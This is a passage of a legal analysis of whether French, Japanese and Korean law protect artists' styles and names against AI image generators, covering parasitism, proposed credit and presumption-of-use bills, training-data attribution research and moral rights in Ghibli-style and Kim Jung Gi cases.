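The French law of 9 February 1895 on artistic fraud makes it a crime to put someone else's name fraudulently on a painting, sculpture, drawing, engraving or piece of music. It also punishes people who imitate an artist's signature to deceive buyers, and dealers who knowingly sell such works. The law applies only to works that are still in copyright.

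The law was meant for people like someone who generates a picture in a living painter's manner, prints it, adds the painter's signature and sells it as genuine. A court might still have to decide whether a printout, or a file that nobody ever prints, counts as a painting or drawing under a list from 1895. In March 2023 the French Senate passed a bill to replace the law with an offence that would cover more kinds of object, as well as lies about matters such as date and provenance. The bill still requires an intention to deceive, so a seller who labels the same print "AI image in the style of" the painter commits no forgery under either text.

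French courts also protect a person's name as an attribute of personality, mainly against uses that cause confusion or other harm. This protection does not depend on a work, so it fits better than Article L.121-1 when someone posts a picture under the name of an artist who had nothing to do with it. It is much weaker against a truthful statement about influence, and a name typed into a private prompt never reaches the public. A model that carries the artist's name, like the one Ogbogu Kalu first released, falls somewhere between these cases. The name is public and attracts users, but the artist would have to show that people thought she was involved or that the use harmed her in some other way.

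Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier treat personality rights, consumer protection and claims for commercial confusion as remedies for deception about where a picture comes from. All three lose most of their force against an imitator who is honest about using AI.

### Parasitism after June 2024

Parasitism is a French unfair competition claim against profiting from another's investment and reputation without paying. It rests on Article 1240 of the Civil Code, the general rule that people must repair the damage their fault causes. *Réparation préjudice parasitisme* (2023), a fact sheet for French courts, describes a business that follows in another's wake and profits unduly from the other's fame or investments. The claim can apply even to an imitator who doesn't mislead the public. But the defendant must have copied, for profit and without justification, an individualised economic value that gives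 a competitive advantage.

Two rulings of 26 June 2024 clarified what a claimant has to prove. One concerned a snorkelling mask sold by the sports chain Decathlon. According to a later judgment, Tribunal judiciaire (2026), Decathlon sued its competitor Intersport and a German supplier in 2017, lost its claim for infringement of a registered design, and won on parasitism. The Cour de cassation dismissed their final appeals in *Arrêt n° 381 FS-B+R* (2024). Decathlon had proved long development work and heavy spending on advertising.

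The furniture chain Maisons du Monde lost on the same day, in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 379 FS-B+R* (2024), because it had not established that its poster had an identified and individualised economic value. The poster was not emblematic of the brand, had seen little use and combined existing images in an ordinary way. *Mise au point utile sur le parasitisme* (Vincent, 2024) says a claimant must prove two things, that the product or service has an identified and individualised economic value and that the defendant intended to ride in the claimant's wake.

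Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think an artist's identity, built up over years of work, can be an economic value of this kind. They add that the artist and the imitator need not compete, sell to the same customers or charge the same prices. The stricter standard even helps artists in one respect, because a purely generated picture has no individualised value, so whoever generated it could not easily sue the next imitator for parasitism.

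The ZEUS case suggests how such a claim might go. The first court rejected the artist's copyright claim but ruled for him on parasitism. On appeal, the judges accepted that his melting logos had an identifiable artistic and economic value, based on evidence of sales and press coverage. The painting had sold for $7,000, so an artist's work does not need to sell for as much as a Monet to meet this first condition. He lost on the question of intention, because the couture house showed that its dripping embroidery came from the multicoloured fringes of one of its own earlier collections, and the court found no wish to exploit his work.

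That defence would be much harder for an AI user who typed the artist's name. A prompt asking for a poster "in the style of" a living illustrator, followed by a campaign built on the result, is fairly direct evidence that the user intended to follow in the illustrator's wake. The prompt may be hard to obtain, but a public advertisement offering pictures in the illustrator's style would be equally good evidence and easier to find. The artist would have a weaker case on intention if the user named no one and instead described the style in words or uploaded a reference picture, though the picture would help if the artist could obtain it.

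The requirement of profit excludes most private use, such as generating a birthday card in an illustrator's style. Kalu gave his model away, so he too might have fallen outside the claim, which would better fit a company that charged for access to the same model. Artists at the start of their careers would struggle to bring the claim because they have little fame or investment to prove.

A successful parasitism claim compensates an artist for commercial free-riding but does not recognise any personal bond between the artist and their style.

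### Should French law protect style?

French writers disagreed about whether the law should protect style before AI generators made the question commercially important. Desbois's principle that ideas circulate freely is the orthodox position. Nadia Walravens, a French scholar of contemporary art and copyright, has argued for a broader notion of artistic form and for protecting artistic ideas through the doctrine of parasitism, because conceptual artists put most of their effort into the idea.

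The Belgian scholar Cabay, in *« Ce sont les regardeurs qui font les tableaux »*, regards the resort to parasitism as a stopgap that reveals a weakness in her theory. If the idea is the substance of the work, he sees no reason to leave it to a branch of law outside copyright. He also notes that Belgium's highest court held in 2009 that imitation alone is not unlawful if it infringes no intellectual property right. His criticism concerns conceptual art, but it applies to painters too. A court that granted relief against every recognisable imitation would create an exclusive right in style without the time limits and exceptions of copyright. The two conditions from June 2024 reduce that danger, but they leave most artists without a claim.

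Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier take a middle position, in which copyright protects the imprint and the law of parasitism protects the artist's economic identity. This is more workable than a general right in style because it relies on evidence that courts already know how to weigh. Its weakness is the word "imprint", which could lead artists to expect protection for a touch or a palette, when the strongest examples are all characters and fictional worlds.

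Other proposals do not rely on individual claims. The German scholar Matthias Leistner would make AI providers pay authors collectively, arguing that their models absorb ideas, motifs and styles from a shared creative heritage. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reject this because it would legitimise the mass use of works for training and attach a new right to material that the law leaves free. They are more open to an idea from the French scholar Valérie-Laure Benabou, a charge on people who choose machine-made pictures over human work. In their version, anyone who shows a purely generated picture to the public would owe a flat fee to a fund for creators. They concede that this is largely unworkable for now, since nobody has to disclose that a picture was generated. The fund would also pay out regardless of whose style a picture followed, unlike a French bill of 2023 that would have required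 AI images to carry the names of the authors behind them.

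## The French bill to name the authors behind an AI image

On 12 September 2023, eight members of France's National Assembly introduced bill no. 1630, which would have made crediting sources a legal duty. *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'intelligence artificielle par le droit d'auteur* (Vuilletet, Pitollat and colleagues, 2023) contains four short articles that would amend the Intellectual Property Code.

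Article 3 would have required any work generated by an AI system to carry the label "œuvre générée par IA" (AI-generated work) and the names of the authors whose works made it possible ("ayant permis d'aboutir à une telle œuvre"). The sponsors put this requirement in the code's chapter on moral rights, and their explanatory notes cite Article L.121-1, although that article covers only an author's own works.

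The other articles dealt with permission and money. Under Article 1, AI software could take in protected works only with permission from their authors or other rights holders. Under Article 2, if an AI created a work "without direct human intervention", only the authors whose works were behind it would own the rights in it. Collecting societies, which license works and share out the income on behalf of many authors, could manage those rights and collect the payments. Under Article 4, if nobody could determine the origin of the sources used to generate a work, the company operating the AI system would pay a tax to a collecting society, at a rate the government would set by decree.

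The bill was carelessly drafted. Article 3 did not state whether the user or the AI company had to add the names, and it set no penalty. The payment clause referred to Article L.133-1 of the code, which deals with library lending of books. Article 4 directed the tax to a body designated in another article, but that article designates none. The bill also did not define "direct human intervention", and if writing a prompt counts as intervention, Article 2 would have covered almost nothing.

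The Assembly referred the bill to its cultural affairs committee, and Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Bill aiming to regulate artificial intelligence through copyright (Bill 1630)* records no later step. President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the Assembly in June 2024. All texts awaiting debate there lapse when a legislature ends, according to Influencia's *Interruption de travaux en cours, suite à la dissolution de l'Assemblée nationale* (2024), so Bill no. 1630 almost certainly lapsed.

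### Could anyone have obeyed it?

Suppose a company trains a generator on two billion pictures by 50 million people, and a user asks it for a dog in a spacesuit. Every training picture adjusted the model's settings a little, so on a literal reading of the bill, all 50 million people made the result possible. At 15 characters per name and 3,000 characters per page, the credit list would fill 250,000 pages. The same list would have to accompany every other picture from that generator, including one of a wedding cake, so readers could not learn from it where the dog came from.

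The bill offered no basis for naming only the ten most influential sources, a list short enough to fit in a caption, and its explanatory notes point towards a longer one. The sponsors wanted to identify the authors whose permission the company should have sought before an algorithm took in their works "alongside thousands of others", which describes everyone in the training data who still has rights.

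The company would not know many of the names, because pictures often circulate online without one. Article 4 provided for a tax in such cases, but companies could easily have paid it routinely. Any large collection of pictures from the web includes some of unknown origin, and a company facing a low tax would have little reason to trace the rest. The bill did not specify whether paying the tax would release the company from naming the authors it could identify.

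Nor did the bill let artists refuse the credit, as Hollie Mengert would probably have wanted to.

### Tracing an output to training pictures

A shorter list would require a way to measure influence. Researchers usually define influence by asking what would have happened without a picture. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, write the influence of training picture i on an output x as

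Δᵢ = V(x; θ₋ᵢ) − V(x; θ)

θ stands for the settings of the model trained on everything, and θ₋ᵢ for those of a model retrained without picture i. V is a score for how the model handles x. If V is the model's error on x, a positive Δᵢ means the model got worse at producing x without picture i. Applying this definition to the two billion pictures in the example would mean retraining the model two billion times.

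Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Up to sign and scale, the estimate is

I = gᵥᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

gᵢ describes how picture i changes the model's settings during training, and gᵥ describes how the score for x responds when the settings change. H⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to some settings than to others. A picture gets a high score if it changes the settings in a direction that matters for x. For a large model, making and storing these calculations for every training picture still takes a lot of computing power and storage.

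In another method, unlearning, the researcher adjusts the model until it does worse on the generated picture. The training pictures it also handles worse than before are the likely influences. Similarity search is much simpler. Software turns every picture into a list of numbers describing its features, then returns the training pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the output.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, compared these approaches by retraining a model. They used a generator trained on about 100,000 captioned photographs, few enough to make retraining possible. For each of 110 generated images, they deleted the training pictures a method ranked as most influential, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much its error on the image rose. They also trained a fast search to copy the rankings of the slow unlearning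 method. The table gives the rise in error in thousandths, and a higher figure means the method found more influential pictures.

| Method of choosing the pictures | Time per generated image | Rise in error after deleting 500 | Rise in error after deleting 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity search (DINO) | 0.01 seconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Influence estimate (D-TRAK) | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
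| Unlearning (AbU+) | 2.28 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Fast search trained on AbU+ rankings | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Even random deletions raised the error by 3.5, so only the increase above 3.5 counts in a method's favour. When the researchers deleted 500 pictures, that increase was a little over half as large for similarity search as for unlearning.

The unlearning method took 2.28 hours to trace an image that the model had made in 21.5 seconds. It has to check every training picture, so if the time grew in proportion, tracing one image through two billion pictures would take about five years on the same processor. The fast search avoids most of that time, but it is hard to verify on a large model. When Wang and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion, retraining the model to check the results would have taken too much computation. They could only test whether the results matched those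 of the unlearning method, and only on 100,000 candidates per image that a similarity search had picked out of 400 million.

These results don't support a top-ten credit list. The smallest deletion in the experiment was 500 pictures, so the experiment did not show that any ten pictures make a noticeable difference. Wang and colleagues add that their fast search only ranks the pictures. It doesn't show how much each one contributed, or whether the influence came mostly from a few pictures or was spread over thousands. A collecting society would need that information to divide the money fairly.

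### Why a close match may be the wrong source

Similarity search finds pictures that look like the output, which may not be the ones that caused it. If the training data contain 200 copies of a popular poster, a search may rank one copy first, but deleting that copy would barely change the output because the other 199 teach the model the same thing. A picture can also influence the output without looking much like it, for instance by teaching the model what a word in the caption means. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that similarity-based methods often perform poorly because they ignore how the model behaves.

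Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this problem by labelling some animal photographs as plants before training, then trying to trace plant images back to their sources. Their method's first pick was correct 97.3% of the time for genuine plants but 37.8% for the mislabelled animals. The best older method reached 40.5% on the animals.

The researchers also tested style, using paintings from a collection called ArtBench that sorts works by movement, such as Impressionism. With five styles, older methods' first pick had the right style between 63% and 96% of the time, and the new method's always did. When the pictures combined a style with a particular object, the older methods got the style right only 10% to 23% of the time, about what guessing would give if the five styles were equally common. The new method got the style right 90% of the time, but found a picture with the right object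 only 30% of the time.

That is real progress on separating style from subject, but the test counts a pick as correct if its label matches. Two Impressionists share a label, so a pick counted as correct could still credit the wrong painter. A matching label also doesn't prove that deleting the picture would have changed the output. An automatic credit list built this way would sometimes name artists who had little to do with the image, which comes close to the false attribution that artists already complain about.

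### When the source is known

Credit is much easier when someone has deliberately chosen one artist. Ogbogu Kalu knew that all 32 of his fine-tuning pictures were Mengert's, and a company that receives a prompt naming an illustrator can record the name automatically. An uploaded reference picture leaves a similar record if the user knows who made it. A law limited to these cases could require a short statement, such as "made with a model fine-tuned on works by [artist]", without requiring anyone to estimate anything.

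Such a statement describes how someone made the picture and should not imply that the artist approved it. It would still be incomplete under bill no. 1630, because Kalu started from Stable Diffusion, which had been trained on a vast number of other people's pictures. A name in a prompt can also overstate an artist's influence, because some newer generators barely respond to artists' names, so it would be more accurate to write that the prompt named the artist than that the picture derives from the artist's work.

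Users could easily avoid the narrower duty by describing the style in words instead. The duty would also need the artist's consent, or at least a right for the artist to refuse.

### The Senate's presumption of use

French legislators have since turned from credit for authors to proof that their works were used. Darcos, Evren and colleagues (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation des contenus culturels*, proposed a presumption that AI providers had used protected works. The six senators filed their bill on 12 December 2025, after talks between rights holders and AI companies had failed. According to the Senate's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA*, the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, found no constitutional or EU-law obstacle but recommended adjustments. The Senate passed the bill unanimously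 in April 2026.

The Senate's wording appears in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026). In a civil dispute, a court would presume that the provider of an AI model or system had used a protected work if some indication from the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption with evidence. The rule would also apply to cases already before the courts.

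An illustrator would no longer have to prove what was in a dataset that only the provider can see. A model bearing her name would be a strong indication that the provider used her work, and so would an output that reproduced part of one of her drawings. Similarity in style alone is less certain, because the bill does not specify how strong an indication must be. The presumption would establish only that the provider used the work, so she would still have to show that the use was unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether an EU exception for text and data mining covers AI training.

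Ludmann (2026), a deputy, proposed a rule in *Amendement N°AC5* for outputs so close in style to an identifiable author's works that the public might confuse them. The author could have asked the provider how it had used those works in training, and a refusal or 60 days of silence would have triggered the presumption. Ludmann stressed that her amendment would not protect style as such. Resemblance would have been a reason to ask for information, which is a sensible use because resemblance is unreliable proof of influence. The committee left the Senate's text unchanged in June 2026, so her proposal did not become part of the bill.

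Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) argues that the presumption would require providers to prove a negative, which it considers impossible, and would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The proof is not always impossible, since a provider that kept its training data could search it for the disputed work. But the objection has some force for pictures, because they circulate in cropped and renamed copies that a search could miss.

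The bill has stalled in the National Assembly and is not yet law. In June 2026 it dropped out of the time reserved for a left-wing group without a debate, as the authors' society SAIF complained in *Abandon de la PPL Darcos* (2026). The cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to Burnod's *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (2026). The next day the far-right Rassemblement national filed a series of further amendments, which Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026) describes as an attempt to slow the bill down. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026) reported on 20 November that the deputies had run out of time before reaching the bill.

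### The EU training-data summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that can include image generators, to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The summary describes a model's sources by dataset and website. It doesn't have to list individual works or their authors, and it doesn't accompany the images the model makes. Maurel (2026) calls the Act's copyright provisions imprecise in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, his report on the Senate bill for the Assembly committee.

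If a summary lists a portfolio site where an illustrator publishes her drawings, she learns that the model may have been trained on them, but not which drawings the company kept after filtering or whether they affected any particular output. Under the Senate bill, she could present the listing to a court as an indication that the company had used her work. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted from the bill's presumption any provider that complied with Article 53. The committee rejected the amendment, which would have let a company escape the presumption by publishing a summary that named none of the artists.

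## Ghibli-style images: style and moral rights in Japan

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to its chatbot, ChatGPT. Users began uploading photographs of themselves and their families and asking for versions in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *My Neighbor Totoro* and *Spirited Away*. Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT 'Ghibli Craze' Sparks Japan's Response* describes the service as popular worldwide. OpenAI allowed these requests because its rules treated studios' styles differently from those of living artists.

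The One Piece director Megumi Ishitani wrote "You've tarnished Ghibli. I'll never forgive you", according to Passionfruit's *Japan Might Make AI Studio Ghibli Pictures Illegal*. DW reported that Studio Ghibli did not react directly. Many people instead shared co-founder Hayao Miyazaki's 2016 remark that AI-generated content was "an insult to life itself". He was responding to a different AI demonstration, so the remark does not show what he thinks of the 2025 images.

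On 16 April 2025, Masato Imai, an opposition politician, asked a House of Representatives committee whether AI-generated Ghibli-style images were legal under the current interpretation of the law. SoraNews24's *Can the Japanese government make AI-generated Ghibli images illegal* (2025) gives the exchange in English, based on a Japanese newspaper report. Hirohiko Nakahara, a senior official at the education and culture ministry, answered that the courts would ultimately decide. He said that similarity in style or ideas alone does not infringe copyright, but that a picture may infringe if it resembles and relies on an existing work. The English translation has "similar to or reliant on", but Japanese law requires both.

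Some headlines gave the wrong impression of this exchange, including PetaPixel's *Japan Considers Making AI-Generated Studio Ghibli Images Illegal* (2025). Imai had asked about existing law, and Nakahara's answer mostly favoured the people making the images.

### Similarity and reliance

Nakahara was restating a position that government advisers had published a year earlier. *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), or the General Understanding on AI and Copyright, explains how current law applies to AI but does not bind the courts. A subcommittee of the Cultural Council (文化審議会) of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright in Japan, wrote it because there were still very few rulings on generative AI.

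The subcommittee listed style among the ideas that copyright does not protect. A picture can therefore infringe only if it meets a two-part test that Japanese courts developed for human artists.

The first part is similarity. Under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, a new work is similar to an earlier one if people can directly perceive the earlier work's essential expressive features in it. Shared ideas and commonplace details do not count.

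The second part is reliance, which means that the new picture draws on the earlier one and does not match it by chance. With human artists, courts usually infer reliance from an opportunity to see the earlier work or from a very close resemblance. AI complicates this, because a user may never have seen a work that the model learned from. The General Understanding covers three situations:

| What the user and the model knew | Is there reliance? |
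|---|---|
| The user knew the work, for example because they uploaded it or typed its title | Yes |
| The user did not know the work, but the model had trained on it | Normally presumed, unless safeguards ensure that the model cannot reproduce its expression |
| The user did not know the work and the model had not trained on it | No; the resemblance is a coincidence |

Studio Ghibli would rarely have trouble showing reliance, because its films are so famous that few users could credibly deny knowing them. Its claim would depend almost entirely on similarity, and a family portrait with soft colours and round faces resembles the films only in style.

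Imai summed up Nakahara's answer by saying that a picture would break the law if it amounted to "Ghibli itself". SoraNews24 doubts anyone could show this, because 15 character designers have worked on the studio's films and *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya* looks nothing like *Spirited Away*. This variety is a good reason not to treat the studio's style as a single work. It matters less when a picture shows a recognisable character, because a court can compare the picture with specific drawings without having to define Ghibli's style.

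If a picture infringes, the copyright owner can ask a court to stop further use even if the user was not at fault. Damages require intent or negligence, and a criminal conviction requires intent. Making a picture for private use at home may be lawful even when posting it online is not.

### Training on one creator's works

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows people to use works without permission if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in them, or to let others enjoy them. Watching a film is enjoyment in this sense, but extracting statistical patterns from its frames is not. The article names data analysis as an example of a permitted use, so it covers most AI training. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) points out that it also covers commercial training, does not let copyright owners opt out and does not require lawful access to the work.

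The exception does not apply if the developer also has an enjoyment purpose. One example in the General Understanding is deliberately overtraining a model so that it reproduces pictures from its training data. The subcommittee also discussed fine-tuning on a small set of one creator's works, as Ogbogu Kalu did with Hollie Mengert's illustrations. It concluded that reproducing a style is not infringement, but that one creator's works may share more than a style.

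Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 30 drawings by one illustrator. If the drawings share only a palette and a way of shading, and the developer wants the model to reproduce only those features, Article 30-4 should allow the copying. If the same red-haired girl appears in all 30 and the developer wants the model to draw her, the drawings share creative expression and Article 30-4 does not apply. The developer would then need permission or another exception, such as the one for private copying.

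Whether the exception applies depends on the developer's purpose at the time of training. An occasional output that resembles a training picture does not prove that the developer wanted such outputs, but the subcommittee said that "remarkably" frequent ones could help prove it. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor who sat on the subcommittee, writes in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that an earlier draft did not include "remarkably". He asked for a change because companies might otherwise think they had to prevent all frequent resemblances to keep the exception.

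The subcommittee was more sharply divided about a second limit. Article 30-4 does not apply if a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Some members thought this could cover a model that takes over the demand for one creator's work, even if its pictures copy only the style. The majority disagreed. According to Ueno, this is the only place where the subcommittee recorded the more cautious members' view in the main text rather than in a footnote.

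Ueno sides with the majority, arguing that competition from a similar style harms no interest that copyright protects. He compares it with reverse engineering of software, where a developer may study a program and build a competing one with the same unprotected algorithms. He also worries that the minority's reading would discourage specialised AI models.

The majority's reading fits the rest of Japanese copyright law better. The minority can reply that the law tells courts to consider harm to a work's potential future market, and that licences to train models on an illustrator's drawings could be such a market. But if losing customers to a similar style counted as such harm, artists could in effect claim their style against anyone who trained a model on it, though not against a human imitator.

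Japanese law may not apply to training done abroad. The General Understanding treats collecting training data on servers in Japan, or sending infringing pictures to users there, as a reason to apply Japanese law. If OpenAI copied Ghibli films on servers abroad, the studio might have to sue over the training under foreign law, but a Japanese court could still hear claims about pictures that reached users in Japan.

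### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The General Understanding still seems to be the main official guidance. An April 2026 progress report from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat, *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026), lists it and a July 2024 checklist as the Agency's work on AI and copyright.

The newer measures concern transparency. In August 2026 the government published a Principles Code for companies that develop or provide generative AI, including foreign companies that serve the Japanese market. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the code asks companies to disclose what kinds of data they trained on and how they collected it. Copyright owners can also ask whether a particular work is in the training data, and companies should answer under certain conditions.

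The code is not legally binding. Companies that decline to follow it have to explain why, but there is no penalty, and they can withhold trade secrets. The code would help an illustrator much less than the French Senate's proposed presumption of use, under which a company that stayed silent would risk losing a lawsuit. A truthful answer could still be valuable, because it would establish the second kind of reliance in the table.

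Japanese publishers and studios have concentrated on close copies. The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an industry group that fights piracy, said in *生成 AI サービスによる著作権侵害の現状と権利保護に関する声明* (2026) that AI services were producing pictures and videos nearly identical to famous Japanese works, some of them in response to unrelated prompts. CODA asked AI companies to investigate and prevent such outputs, and to stop training on its members' works without permission if the outputs continued.

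If CODA is right about the unrelated prompts, the frequent copies can suggest, under the General Understanding, that the developer had an enjoyment purpose. They also make a court more likely to hold the AI company responsible as well as the user, particularly if the company knew of the problem and did nothing. Nakano (中野, 2026) reports in *AIによるイラスト／キャラクター生成の著作権法上の問題点* that OpenAI considers users responsible if an image infringes someone's rights. That is a reasonable starting point when the user asked for a famous character, but much less reasonable when the user did not.

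CODA adds that some services, when asked about such a picture, name the work it resembles. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chatbots often named the wrong artist in Fu and Conde's tests. A chatbot can also recognise a famous character without having copied it into that picture.

According to a SoraNews24 headline, sales of sexualised AI-generated *Evangelion* and *Yu-Gi-Oh* art have led to criminal charges of copyright infringement. Both are well-known franchises with recognisable characters, so such cases do not suggest that the police would pursue someone just for imitating an anime style.

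### Moral rights and three pictures

The subcommittee dealt mainly with economic rights and left moral rights for later discussion. How moral rights apply to Ghibli-style images therefore has to be worked out from the Copyright Act.

Article 19 lets authors decide whether their real name, a pseudonym or no name appears when someone presents their work, or an adaptation of it, to the public. Article 20 lets authors object to changes made against their will, apart from some unavoidable ones. They do not have to show that the change harmed their reputation. The Supreme Court has applied Article 20 to memory cards that altered the story of the video game *Tokimeki Memorial*.

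Under Article 113(11), using a work in a way that harms the author's honour or reputation counts as infringing moral rights, even if the work is unchanged. This provision is 113(7) in an older translation from CRIC. Infringing moral rights can also be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to five million yen.

Article 121 makes it a separate offence to distribute copies of a work under the name of someone who is not its author. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one million yen, or both. Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970) gives the article in English.

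The table shows the result under each of these four articles for a family photo in Ghibli style, a new picture of Totoro (the large forest spirit from the film) and a film still that a user has altered with AI. The results under the first three articles are for pictures published without permission.

| Provision | Family photo in Ghibli style | Totoro in a new scene | Altered film still |
|---|---|---|---|
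| Attribution (19) | No claim for Ghibli | Probable claim if the credit is missing or wrong | Strong claim if the credit is missing or wrong |
| Integrity (20) | No claim for Ghibli | Probable claim | Strong claim |
| Honour or reputation (113(11)) | Very unlikely | Only if the use is degrading | Only if the use is degrading |
| False author's name (121) | Possible for prints sold as Miyazaki's work | Possible for prints sold as Miyazaki's work | Possible for prints sold under a false name |

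The family photo does not use any particular Ghibli work, so the studio has no claim under Articles 19 and 20. However, a photographer could have a moral rights claim. If a couple uploads a professional wedding photo and posts the Ghibli-style version, the photographer's composition and lighting may still be recognisable. The photographer could then argue that the couple changed the photo against the photographer's will.

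Article 113(11), like the Berne Convention, requires that the harmful use be of the author's work. That is an obstacle for Ishitani's complaint that the images "tarnished" Ghibli, even though it sounds like the kind of harm the article covers. A lawyer could point to OpenAI's use of the films in training, but training does not show them to anyone.

A picture of Totoro contains protected expression, such as the character's outline, ears and chest markings. A user who typed the name clearly relied on the film. Putting Totoro in a new pose or changing the design alters the author's work, so Article 20 probably applies alongside the economic rights. Article 113(11) would also apply if the picture were pornographic or advertised a loan company, but a picture of Totoro in a forest is unlikely to damage the author's reputation.

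The altered still is the clearest case because the user changes an identifiable frame. Article 30-4 doesn't cover uploading the frame if the user wants a similar picture back. Studio Ghibli has put 400 images from eight of its films online for free download, according to another SoraNews24 headline, but permission to download a picture may not include permission to alter it. The claim weakens as the AI changes more of the frame, until nobody can recognise the essential features of the original and only the style is left.

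In the last two cases, a use that is lawful under Article 30-4 could in theory still infringe Article 20, because under Article 50 the exceptions to economic rights do not affect moral rights.

### False signatures on AI pictures

Article 121 seems to best fit the case of someone selling an AI picture as a Miyazaki original, since it does not require the seller to have copied any of his works. But it has two gaps. The Act defines distribution as transferring or lending copies to the public, so the offence covers selling prints but probably not posting a picture online. The copies must also be of a "work", which under Japanese law requires human creativity.

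A picture made from a short prompt may not qualify as a work. According to the General Understanding, giving detailed instructions that specify creative expression and repeatedly revising the prompt after looking at the results both count in favour of protection. Making many attempts or choosing the best picture does not count by itself. In June 2025 the legal scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura wrote in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (田村, 2025) that no Japanese dispute over whether an AI output is a work had yet been reported.

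Oddly, this means a forger who spends hours refining a fake Miyazaki could commit the offence, while one who types a single line might not. The second forger could still face a fraud charge for deceiving buyers. An honest label such as "AI image in Ghibli style" falls outside Article 121 because it does not name Miyazaki or the studio as the author.

### Who could sue for Ghibli

Article 16 gives authorship of a film to the people who made a creative contribution to it as a whole, for example by directing, producing or filming it or by supervising its art. Miyazaki would seem to qualify for *My Neighbor Totoro* because he directed it. Article 29 normally gives the economic rights to the company that made the film. The studio could therefore sue someone for copying a still, but Miyazaki would have to bring the moral rights claim over changes to it.

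Article 15 takes priority where it applies. It makes an employer the author of a work if employees created it on the employer's initiative and as part of their job, and the employer published it under its own name. A contract or work rules can provide otherwise. If a Ghibli film met these conditions, the studio would hold both the economic and the moral rights. By contrast, in the traditional European account that Rigamonti describes, only a human being can have moral rights.

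The answer can also differ between a film and the drawings behind it. An employee's character sketch may belong to the studio under Article 15, while a freelancer who drew a similar sketch would usually be its author. Screen credits do not settle who authored a drawing. SoraNews24 notes that Miyazaki has had no character design credit since *Laputa*, which predates *Totoro*, but he could still have drawn or shaped the characters.

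Akihiko Yamashita's career shows why it would be hard to give the studio rights in its style as well. He designed characters for three Ghibli films, including *Howl's Moving Castle*, and later designed similar ones for another studio's film, *Mary and The Witch's Flower*. If Ghibli owned the style, it might have been able to stop him from drawing in his own manner after he left.

### Remedies outside copyright law

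Under the General Understanding, someone who produces large numbers of pictures in a creator's style could still be liable in tort, the general law of civil wrongs, if they intentionally or negligently harm the creator's business or personal interests. This claim is the nearest Japanese counterpart to French parasitism, but a 2011 Supreme Court ruling makes it hard to use. The court held that using material the Copyright Act does not protect is not normally a tort. The claimant must show harm to some other legally protected interest, not just that the imitator benefited from the style.

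Deception would be a stronger basis for a claim. A company that advertised its AI pictures as official Ghibli products would be misusing the studio's name and misleading customers, whatever the pictures looked like. Most people who posted Ghibli-style family portraits in 2025 did not present them as official products.

In July 2026 Japan's Justice Ministry drafted a report calling for the protection of famous people's voices as well as their portraits against generative AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to protect rights of voices over generative AI use* (2026). That protection could help a voice actor in a Ghibli film, but it would not cover a drawing style, which is neither a voice nor a portrait.

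Public criticism can work faster than any of these claims. Nakano recounts that in April 2024 the Japan Coast Guard stopped distributing a pamphlet with an AI-generated illustration after many people complained that it might infringe copyright. The critics did not have to identify a copied work or win a lawsuit. However, such pressure works much better on a public agency than on anonymous users.

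## Kim Jung Gi's drawings: Korean law and a model made by a French developer

Kim Jung Gi was a South Korean comics artist who drew huge, crowded scenes in ink from memory, often in front of an audience. He died unexpectedly on 3 October 2022, aged 47. Three days later, a former French game developer known online as 5you announced on Twitter that, as a homage, he had trained a model to draw in Kim's style. According to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022), 5you took Kim's illustrations from Google Images without permission from the artist or his publishers and used them to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Anyone could type a short prompt and get a battlefield or a food market that looked like Kim's work.

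5you's post, which Creative Bloq reproduces, invited people to use the model and added "credit plz", apparently meaning credit for himself as the person who trained it. The comic book writer Dave Scheidt replied that "AI bros" were already replicating Kim's style and demanding credit less than a week after his death. Other critics thought the pictures were poor and missed the subtlety of Kim's line and the character in his faces. 5you also received death threats. He answered the critics that even a perfect model would not replace an artist's mind and talent, and that his was just a new way of exploring Kim's style. A few people defended him, and one asked why imitation was good by hand but evil by computer.

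After Hollie Mengert told a reporter what she disliked about the model of her work, its maker took her name off it. Kim had died, so he could not object. Haruka Fukui, a manga artist in Tokyo, told Nieman Lab that artists cannot express their intentions after death, and wished that people would at least ask the family. Korean law gives the family some legal recourse, but a lawsuit against 5you would have faced several obstacles.

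### Moral rights in the Korean act

The Korean Copyright Act gives authors three moral rights, in Articles 11 to 13. Three further provisions add to them.

| Article | Rule | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|
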